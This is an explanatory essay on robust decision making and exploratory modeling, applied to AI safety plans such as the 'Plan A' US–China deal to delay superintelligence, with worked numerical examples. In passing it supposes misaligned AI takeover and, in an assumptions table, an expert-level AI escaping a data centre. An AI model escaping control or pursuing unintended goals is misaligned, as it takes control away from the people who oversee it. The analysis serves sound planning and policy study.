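# Robust decision making and exploratory modeling for testing AI plans that are only partly achieved

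## Planning without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for comparing plans when decision makers cannot agree on how likely different futures are. The research institute RAND developed it for public policy and uses it in areas such as water planning, energy and coastal protection. An analyst uses a computer model to test a proposed plan in many possible futures, looks for the conditions under which the plan misses its goals, and changes the plan. RDM depends on exploratory modeling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, rather than to predict the future. A separate method, info-gap analysis, measures how wrong a planner's best estimate can be before the plan's performance falls below a stated minimum.

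Plans for a safe transition to very capable AI are well suited to such tests. A plan might need governments to sign an agreement, the agreement to hold back the most dangerous work for some years, and safety researchers to use those years well. Each of these can happen in part. For example, all but one of the important governments might sign, or a delay meant to last five years might last eighteen months. Someone who has analyzed only the case in which the whole plan succeeds would not know how much an eighteen-month delay would help.

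### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces shape the outcome, the probabilities to put into those models, and the value of the possible outcomes. An insurer's situation is easier. It does not know which houses will burn this year, but it can set a premium using decades of records that show what share of houses burn.

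AI planning has trouble with all of them, most visibly the probabilities. Timing matters because a plan that needs five years of preparation fails if the systems it is meant for arrive in two.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

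The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates from a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the latest results of the AI Impacts survey of researchers who publish in leading machine-learning venues.

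| Forecasters | What arrives | Date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as defined above | median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
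| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as defined above | median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread, but the difference in required skill should push the dates the other way. The AI Futures group's white-collar milestone, AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, requires more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile, yet its date is about two decades earlier. The institute's panelists were also forecasting the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which would take longer to show up. Their median assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median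 expert thought 80 percent likely. These details seem unlikely to add up to twenty years.

The conditions attached to the dates matter more for a planner. In August the AI Futures Project specified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone proposing a delay should add it to that baseline. The institute's respondents may have already allowed for some slowdown, so adding a two-year pause to their 2050 date could count part of the pause twice.

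Asking a single group of people does not settle much either. The AI Impacts respondents gave dates 56 years apart for two questions that sound nearly the same, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. In the other survey, the experts' median forecast was a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of one after 2065.

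One could try to settle the matter by track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. That is a fair reason to lean toward the earlier dates, but the period is short, and the people who gave those dates have also been surprised. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. The jump to 2027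 came less than three months later.

An estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, prompted the jump. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even their most aggressive model-based forecast in August had given less than a 4 percent chance. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new dates could move again. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

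The same episode shows the disagreement over models. In August the forecasters had chosen values for their model in three ways, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup it gives to programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign. But all three used the same model, so their agreement was little evidence about whether the model had the right form. Doubt about a model's form, as distinct from the values put into it, is called structural uncertainty. In the November update, the group looked for explanations of its miss in both the model's form and its values, and reached no strong conclusion.

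Suppose everyone accepted the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, a 10 percent chance (up from 5 percent a year earlier) that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their values could still lead them to disagree about how many years of delay in medical and economic gains would be right to accept to halve that chance.

### Predict, then act

The standard way to make a decision under uncertainty is to list the possible futures, agree on how likely each one is, work out how well each strategy does in each future, and choose the strategy with the highest probability-weighted average. In symbols, this is the strategy *i* with the largest sum over *j* of p(j) × u(i, j), where p(j) is the probability of future *j* and u(i, j) is the value of strategy *i* in that future. People who work on RDM call this "predict, then act". It works very well when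 the probabilities are good.

Suppose two people have an appointment across town in 45 minutes. The car takes 20 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a jam. The train takes 40 minutes either way. If the chance of a jam is p, the car takes 20 + 50p minutes on average, which is faster than the train when p is below 0.4. One of them thinks p is 0.3, expects the car to take 35 minutes, and chooses the car. The other thinks p is 0.5, expects it to take 45 minutes, and chooses the train. They disagree about the traffic, and they can't settle that without better data.

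The average is also misleading. At p = 0.3 the car takes 35 minutes on average, well within the 45 available, but no actual journey takes 35 minutes. The car arrives early seven times in ten and misses the appointment the other three.

RDM reverses the order. It starts with a strategy, here the car, and looks for what would make it fail, such as a jam. The two people can agree that a jam is possible while still disagreeing about p, so they look for a change that deals with it, such as taking the train or checking the traffic report before they leave. Probabilities come in at the end, when the question is easier because they need to know only whether p is above or below 0.4. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same choice, but if their estimates are 0.3 and 0.5 they still disagree about what to do, and the traffic report is worth checking.

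There is also a political argument for this order. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that prediction-based methods can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions when uncertainty is deep. If advocates justify a policy by a forecast, opponents can attack the forecast instead of the policy. For example, an AI safety law justified by the claim that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 would lose much of its public justification if 2028 began without it, even if the law would be a good one for 2031.

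Choosing which futures to simulate involves a judgment about probability even if nobody writes one down, because leaving a future out treats it as impossible. An analyst who tested an AI plan only against arrival dates from 2035 to 2065 would have ruled out the whole November forecast without arguing against it. The range of futures therefore needs as much scrutiny as a forecast would. Users of RDM also bring probabilities back in, often as a set of competing distributions, without treating any one as authoritative. They disagree with the standard approach about when to introduce probabilities and how much the decision should then depend on them.

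### Robustness, graceful degradation and cliff edges

Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and when judged by the different values of the people involved. The train in the example is robust. It never arrives late, though driving is 20 minutes faster when the road is clear.

The terms "graceful degradation" and "cliff edge" describe how a plan's benefit changes as one of its assumptions falls further short. Degradation is graceful when the benefit shrinks roughly in proportion to the shortfall. For example, someone plans to save 200 a month for ten years, which makes 24,000 without interest, but manages only 150 a month and ends up with 18,000. Saving a quarter less each month leaves them with a quarter less at the end.

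A cliff edge is a point past which a small further shortfall destroys most of the benefit. For example, a traveller who plans to reach the airport an hour before the gate closes can be fifty minutes late and lose only some comfort, but will miss the flight if the delay reaches sixty-one minutes. Testing the plan against delays of ten and twenty minutes would reveal no problem, so tests have to include large shortfalls as well as likely ones.

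A plan can have one of these properties without the other. Saving 20 a month degrades as gracefully as saving 200, but it is a poor plan in every future. A traveller who leaves five hours early still faces a cliff edge, but the plan is robust because hardly any plausible delay is long enough to reach it. Planners may not know whether a given AI plan has a cliff edge. If safety research produces useful results every year, half of the planned delay may bring about half of the benefit. If the benefit depends on one technique that takes four years to finish, a two-year delay may bring almost none. A planner who does not know which is true can test the plan under both assumptions.

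### Where the methods came from

The methods grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s RAND was putting a lot of work into computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the coming war. The modelers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody would trust. Steven Bankes answered in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of model. One kind gathers all the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. Exploratory models instead show what follows from each of many assumptions. In the same period, to help the US Army after the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning, a way of finding the assumptions that would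 make a plan fail if they proved false. The 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out robust decision making as a method for long-term policy. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer in Israel, developed info-gap theory separately.

### The RDM cycle

An RDM study goes through five steps, usually more than once.

1. **Frame the decision.** The parties list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, and the relationships that link actions and uncertainties to goals.
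2. **Evaluate strategies.** Analysts run each strategy through many futures, where a future is one full set of values for everything that the planner does not control, and keep every result.
3. **Find vulnerabilities.** They search the results for simple conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it does not.
4. **Weigh trade-offs.** The parties compare what each strategy gains and gives up under those conditions, and how likely the conditions would have to be to change their choice.
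5. **Revise.** They add or alter actions to deal with the weaknesses they found, and put the new strategy through the same tests.

The futures can number in the hundreds or the millions, so the method became practical only once computing was cheap. People propose the strategies, and the computer searches for futures in which a favourite strategy does badly, which people tend not to do themselves.

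Lempert, Popper and Bankes demonstrated the cycle on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They started with fixed near-term strategies and found that none was robust. Next they tried strategies that set a near-term milestone, and looked for the future in which the milestone did the most damage. That led them to a version they called Safety Valve, which relaxes the milestone if meeting it costs too much. They then found Safety Valve's worst case and examined how likely it would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.

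## Turning an AI plan into a list of assumptions that can fail

Before analysts can test a plan in many futures, they need to know what it depends on. Published AI plans tend to be long documents that mix recommendations with predictions, and their writers omit some assumptions they take for granted. Assumption-based planning uncovers these assumptions, and the XLRM frame then sorts the problem into parts that a computer model can use.

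### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's procedure starts from an existing plan. Suppose a school plans to move into a new building on 1 September.

1. The planners list everything that has to be true for the plan to work. The completion date is easy to find because it is in the builder's contract. To find less obvious assumptions, they go through the plan's actions and ask what each one needs in order to help. Hiring ten more teachers, for example, helps only if enough families choose the new site.
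2. They mark the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, and the vulnerable ones, which could plausibly fail while the plan is running. The completion date is both. The school also needs the state to keep paying for schools, but the state is very unlikely to stop before September. The playground could easily be late, but lessons can start without it.
3. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, they choose signposts, which are observable signs that it is failing. One would be a building with no roof at the end of March.
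4. They choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as a bonus for the builder for finishing early.
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as renting the old building until December.

As with the car and the train, two school governors can agree on these precautions without agreeing on how likely a late building is.

The procedure has a weakness when a plan succeeds only in part, because it treats each assumption as either holding or failing. A building that is a week late looks the same on the list as one that is a year late, although the rent until December covers only the shorter delay. To find out how much of the benefit remains, planners have to replace the assumption with a quantity, such as the number of weeks the building is late.

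### The XLRM frame

Lempert, Popper and Bankes used the XLRM frame in their 2003 book, and analysts still use it for the first step of an RDM study. Each letter stands for one part of the problem:

- X is the uncertainties outside the planner's control. For the school, this is the date on which the builder finishes, which could be any time from July to the following spring.
- L is the policy levers, the actions that the planner can take. The school can pay the bonus and rent the old building.
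- R is the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. Here a simple sum is enough: the weeks without classrooms are the weeks between the end of the old lease, or 1 September if there is none, and the day the new building opens.
- M is the measures of success. The school might count weeks of lost lessons and money spent.

The assumption that the builder finishes by September is now a range of dates under X, so the school can compare a week's delay with a year's.

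Whether something belongs under X or L depends on who is planning. Renting the old building is a lever for the school, but a parent choosing between schools can't control it and should treat it as an uncertainty. The same question comes up for AI plans, where much depends on what governments decide.

### Plan A and what it depends on

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast, published *AI 2040*. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

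*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the plan and its supplements for the consultancy TIMEWELL. The group wrote the plan as a story, partly to check that a detailed account of its success would be coherent. In 2029 the US president proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, each country inspects the other's data centres, and all new training stops while the countries install devices to verify the pause. Research restarts in 2030 at a controlled pace, and almost all of it is public. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries pause at that level while these AIs help with alignment research, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. In 2040 the countries allow a careful move to superintelligence.

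In XLRM terms, the levers (L) are actions the US government can take, such as proposing the deal, admitting inspectors and requiring companies to publish their research. The uncertainties (X) include China's response to the proposal, the number of hidden chips, how long the deal lasts and how difficult alignment is. The relationships (R) are the group's models of AI progress, covert projects and the economy. The measures (M) include the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people did not intend.

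Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave realistically. This assumption makes sense for advice to a president, who can treat American consent as a lever, but for someone deciding whether to spend the next two years campaigning for Plan A, American consent is one of the largest uncertainties.

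The table lists the plan's main assumptions. The shortfalls in the last column are invented examples.

| Assumption | In Plan A | A partial shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI would fully automate AI research in 2030, and the deal comes in 2029 | Automation arrives in 2028 |
| Agreement | The US and China sign, and most other countries join within the year | The US and its allies regulate alone |
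| Finding the chips | Neither side hides more than about 1% of AI computing power | 5% stays hidden |
| Covert projects | A secret project on hidden chips needs more than a decade to become dangerous | It needs six years |
| Duration | The deal lasts until 2040 | It collapses in 2033 |
| Control | People can safely use expert-level AIs that they do not yet trust | One AI escapes from a data centre |
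| Research | People and AIs together solve alignment by about 2040 | They are halfway there in 2040 |
| Reversal | If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing power built since it began | Half of it survives |

Most of these assumptions are load-bearing, so it is more useful to ask which are vulnerable. The timing assumption already looks weak, because in November the same group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone close to full automation of AI research, would arrive in 2027. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years late.

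Critics most often doubt the assumption that America and China would agree to a deal. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it shares many American worries about AI and is behind in the race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that whatever makes the deal attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, would also make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Who is right depends on whether both governments will come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. If they do, Friedman's objection is much weaker, but there is little evidence yet of how frightened they would have to be.

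The agreement could also begin with one country. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress builds largely on American progress.

Alexander looks to arms control to judge how long a deal might last. The two START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the second was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These precedents are too few and too different to give a probability, but they show that a deal could end in 2033. The group set the plan's pace with this in mind, so the countries develop AI as fast as they safely can because they expect the deal to fail eventually.

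The research assumption depends on AI doing most of the work. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed, he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough. A shortfall in the AIs' usefulness could therefore hurt the plan as much as a shortfall in time. As a hedging action, the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. But a longer pause needs a longer-lasting deal, so this hedge makes the plan depend more on the deal's duration.

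An essay by Algorism, a project that promotes a code of conduct for people and AIs, points out a less obvious assumption, that officials will honestly interpret the evidence from inspectors and monitoring devices while under great pressure. The plan's own appendix on failure includes cases in which the monitoring works but regulators still approve unsafe systems because they defer to the companies or want to believe in their own success. The essay was drafted with AI systems, and its remedy, six commitments for leaders, is much vaguer than its diagnosis. The assumption still belongs on the list because better monitoring would not prevent this failure.

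### What happens if Plan A falls short

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, says the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". The blogger thezvi quotes his reasons in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt says that verification and very strong transparency help a lot by themselves, and that a badly executed version can develop into a better one. He is claiming that the plan degrades gracefully, but the quoted statement gives no figures to support this.

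Hamamoto reports the closest thing to figures, a comparison of Plan A with the other choices the US could make in 2029. Eli Lifland, another author, estimated how each choice would turn out if the US attempted it, and five authors gave odds that each will happen.

| Plan | What the US does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
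|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates at home, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

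Another plan, Plan S, would halt the most advanced AI development for at least a few years. Lifland did not score it. The group has some sympathy for it but expects that the halt would be unstable.

The plans in the table differ in more than how much time they provide, so the table can't be read as a response curve, a graph of benefit against shortfall. Plan C has only about five weeks more than Plan D, but its chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 points higher. Plan A has almost five years more than Plan C, and its chance is 32 points higher. Something other than time must explain much of the first gain, probably the leading company's decision to put more of its resources into safety. The plans also differ in their side effects, since sabotage under Plan B could start a war. The row for Plan B therefore doesn't show what three years of Plan A's six would be worth.

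Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His colleagues would not all choose the same numbers. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, whereas Lifland's table implies a 28 percent chance of a misaligned takeover. Those are not identical outcomes, and Lifland was allowing for a range of good and bad implementations. In the same interview, the authors put the odds of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, slightly higher than in the table.

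These alternatives cover some of the ways Plan A could fail. The Plan C story begins with negotiations failing because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the US refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company pauses briefly, and then the race resumes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written, thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. A deal that both countries sign and then break after four years is a different problem, and the plan's main protection against it has drawn the most serious criticism.

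### Why a broken deal could be worse than no deal

Under Plan A the countries hold back improvements in AI software but keep building data centres, because larger AI systems with simple designs may be easier to understand and control. If the deal collapses, somebody can use the new computing power to race.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster that race would be. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040, after four tenfold steps, it would be roughly 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take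 about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Kokotajlo accepts that this is a danger, and the group's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US puts its new data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily reach them, and China puts its new ones in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending them encrypted messages. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres and stops sending the messages.

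For this to work, the other side has to detect the cheating almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could be too long. It then has to be willing and able to destroy the data centres before the cheater can defend them. Forethought is most worried about willingness. If the US cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and starting an exchange in which both countries lose their new data centres. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the US could quickly rebuild. The exchange would also weaken China's position. On Forethought's figures, it would go from about half as much computing power as the US to a tenth as much. Nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because the threat of retaliation, which normally stops a country from attacking, could here stop China from punishing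 the cheating.

If Forethought is right, Plan A's response curve could fall below zero, meaning that a deal that collapsed in 2033 would leave the world in more danger than no deal. How likely this is depends partly on the danger without a deal. A faster explosion adds little risk if the default path is almost certain to end in extinction, but it could add a lot if that risk is 10 percent and an explosion is unlikely without the extra chips. Researchers would also have learned more about alignment in the years before the collapse, and nobody has shown whether that benefit would outweigh the added danger.

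Forethought still thinks Plan A's basic logic is sound. The plan would start by limiting the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is much easier than persuading countries to destroy them. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and systems improved through software are probably harder to make safe.

### The example plan

Plan A has too many parts for anyone to check a stress test of it by hand, so the methods are easier to learn on a smaller plan. The plan below is invented. It is not a model of Plan A, and its numbers are not estimates of anything real.

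A government expects dangerously capable AI in one year. It wants an international agreement that would delay this by another four years, and its safety researchers need four years of work at the planned rate to finish. It does not know how much of the delay it will get or how productive the research will be. Let p be the share of the delay achieved, from 0 (none) to 1 (all four years). Let r be research productivity relative to the plan, so r = 0.5 means half as productive as planned. Let S be the safety work done as a share of the work needed.

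The delay-first variant spreads its research over whatever time is available. That is the one year it has anyway plus 4p years of delay, so

S = r(1 + 4p)/4.

For example, if the agreement lasts eighteen months and research goes as planned, p is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and S is (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625. The researchers have finished five-eighths of the work when the dangerous systems arrive.

The hedged variant spends part of its effort on research that does not depend on the delay. It hires extra teams immediately and, at the planned productivity, gets two years' worth of work done whether or not the agreement happens. This leaves less money for later, so each year of delay adds only half a year's worth of work, and the full delay adds two years' worth. Its formula is

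S = r(2 + 2p)/4.

If all goes to plan, with p = 1 and r = 1, S is 5/4 = 1.25 for delay-first and 4/4 = 1.0 for hedged. Delay-first therefore has a year's worth of work to spare, and hedged has none. If there is no delay and r = 1, delay-first does a quarter of the work and hedged does half.

| Part | In the example plan |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | p, the share of the four-year delay achieved (0 to 1); r, research productivity relative to plan |
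| L, levers | Choose delay-first or hedged |
| R, relationships | Delay-first: S = r(1 + 4p)/4. Hedged: S = r(2 + 2p)/4 |
| M, measure | S, the share of the needed safety work done; at S = 1 the work is complete |

In Dewar's terms, the assumptions that the delay lasts and that research stays productive are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and choosing the hedged variant is a hedging action in case the delay doesn't last. This choice gives up 0.25 of S if everything goes well.

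The table also leaves some assumptions out. It fixes the one year available anyway and the four years of research needed, though a real planner would be unsure of both. S measures work, not safety, so it does not show how much benefit an unfinished job would bring. The formulas let p and r vary separately, but an agreement that restricted computing power could both lengthen the delay and slow the safety researchers.

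## Exploratory modeling: running the plan through many futures

The two formulas of the example plan are already a very small model. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, writes any model in the XLRM frame as M = f(X, L), where f stands for the relationships. In the example plan, X is p and r, L is the choice between the two variants, and M is S. Exploratory modeling calculates S for many values of p and r.

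### Choosing the futures

The first step is to choose a range for each uncertainty, wide enough to include whatever any party thinks plausible. In the example plan, p runs from 0 to 1 by definition. Suppose nobody expects the research to go faster than planned, or less than half as fast, so r runs from 0.5 to 1.

The next step is to choose points within those ranges. A full grid takes a few values of each uncertainty and includes every combination of them. Five values of p and five of r make 25 futures, so testing both variants in each takes 50 runs. Ten uncertainties with five values each make 5^10 futures, or about 9.8 million. If the model takes a minute per run, testing a single strategy would take more than eighteen years.

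Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer runs. To get 1,000 futures, the computer divides each uncertainty's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from every slice, and combines the values of different uncertainties at random. At a minute per run, this takes less than seventeen hours and tests 1,000 different values of each uncertainty instead of five.

The table does the same for the example plan with five futures. The slices are 0.2 wide for p and 0.1 wide for r, and each value is the midpoint of its slice to keep the arithmetic simple.

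| Future | p | r | S, delay-first | S, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Analysts store all the rows because they don't know yet which questions they will want to ask. Nobody asked at the start how much delay would make the two variants break even, but the rows can be used to answer that. Hedged gets more done when p is below 0.5, delay-first gets more done when p is above 0.5, and they tie at 0.5, which is two years of delay. The formulas give the same tie point whatever r is, since 1 + 4p equals 2 + 2p when p = 0.5.

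Neither variant finishes the work in any of the five futures, but this is little evidence of how likely either is to finish, because the sampling spreads futures evenly over the ranges regardless of how probable they are. With many more futures over the same ranges, delay-first would finish the work in about 5 percent of them. If the analyst raised the upper limit of r from 1 to 1.5, delay-first would finish in about 25 percent. The plan would be the same in both cases, so readers can't interpret a share of futures without knowing the ranges.

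People disagree about how finely to sample. Steinmann quotes Davis, Bankes and Egner, who argued in 2007 that the two ends of a range and a few points between them are usually enough, unless the results change sharply somewhere. He replies that complex systems often do change sharply, and an analyst can't always tell in advance whether they will. Sparse sampling can also miss combinations of unfavorable conditions. With ten uncertainties, the futures in which all ten fall in the worse half of their ranges make up only 1/1,024 of the space. A sample of 1,000 futures would include about one of these on average, and might include none.

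### The EMA Workbench

Software now does most of this work. The Exploratory Modeling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench, a free Python package developed by Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology, follows the XLRM frame. The user writes the model as a function, which for the example plan would be two lines, and declares p and r as uncertainties with their ranges, the variant as a lever and S as an outcome. The software draws the futures, runs both variants in all of them on several processors at once, and returns the inputs and results of every run in matching order.

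The workbench can also analyze runs from another program. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* does this with a table of 882 runs from a published study. The table covers nine uncertainties, such as the total supply of biomass, and 89 of the runs are marked as cases of interest. Scenario discovery is the search for what those 89 runs have in common. The new analysis produced slightly different numbers from the original but reached the same conclusions. This check was possible only because the original researchers had kept and shared their runs.

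The software doesn't check whether the model is right. If the formula for S is wrong, it is wrong in every run.

Users can also have the computer propose strategies. In many-objective robust decision making, an extension of RDM, a search program looks for strategies that do well on several measures at once. The original version searched in a single reference future and tested the results in other futures afterwards. This can go wrong even with the example plan, because if the reference future is p = 1 and r = 1, delay-first comes out ahead and the search would never suggest hedging. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, searched in several futures chosen to be unfavourable and different from each other. On a standard test problem about lake pollution, they found strategies that were more robust and offered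 a wider variety of trade-offs.

### Why one assumption at a time is not enough

A common way to test a plan is to check what happens if each assumption fails while the others hold. Delay-first does well on this test. If the agreement delivers only three of its four years, p is 0.75 and S = (1 + 3)/4 = 1.0, so the researchers still finish. If the agreement delivers all four years but research is only 80 percent as productive as planned, S = 0.8 × 5/4 = 1.0, so they finish in this case too.

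Either shortfall alone uses up the plan's spare year of work, so if both happen, S = 0.8 × 4/4 = 0.8 and a fifth of the work is missing. An analyst could correctly report that the plan can survive a lost year and that it can survive slower research, but most readers would conclude that it can survive both at once.

The number of untested cases grows quickly with the number of assumptions. Ten assumptions that each hold or fail make 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Testing the failure of one assumption at a time covers eleven of these, including the case where everything holds. Adding every pair of failures brings the total to 56. The table of Plan A's assumptions has eight rows, or 256 combinations, but people debating the plan mostly consider the rows one at a time.

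Combined failures may be likely enough to matter because the two shortfalls may have a common cause. For example, a quarrel between governments could end the agreement early and also stop their scientists from sharing results. When each shortfall has a one-in-five chance, both happen one time in 25 if they are unrelated, but one time in five if they always occur together. Joint testing finds the failure without needing these probabilities.

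### Response curves and the rules behind them

Running the plan with r fixed at 1 and p falling from 1 to 0 gives a response curve for each variant.

| p | Years of delay | S, delay-first | S, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Turning S into a benefit, such as the amount of danger removed, takes another rule, and at least two are reasonable:

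- Under the proportional rule, benefit equals S up to a maximum of 1. Half of the work removes half of the danger, and work beyond what is needed adds nothing.
- Under the threshold rule, benefit is 1 if S is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. An unfinished job removes no danger at all.

| p | Delay-first, proportional | Hedged, proportional | Delay-first, threshold | Hedged, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
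| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, losing one year of delay does not reduce the benefit of delay-first, and losing more reduces it gradually. Under the threshold rule, the benefit drops to zero if the delay is shorter than three years. If the agreement ends one month short of that, S is 0.98 but there is no benefit.

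The rule also changes which variant looks better. Under the proportional rule, the hedged variant is worth having if the delay might turn out shorter than two years. Under the threshold rule, which counts only finished work, the hedged variant is never better when r = 1, and it fails if the agreement falls even a day short. It would be better only if research went more than a third faster than planned. So although the hedged variant is meant to insure against a short delay, it is the more fragile of the two under the threshold rule.

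The plan is the same in both halves of the table. The modeler's choice of rule determined whether its value falls gradually or suddenly. Anyone who hears that a plan is "robust to partial implementation" should therefore ask what the modeler or author assumed about the value of unfinished work.

This is structural uncertainty in a small model. A study of how long past treaties lasted might reduce the uncertainty about p, but treaty data would not show which benefit rule is right.

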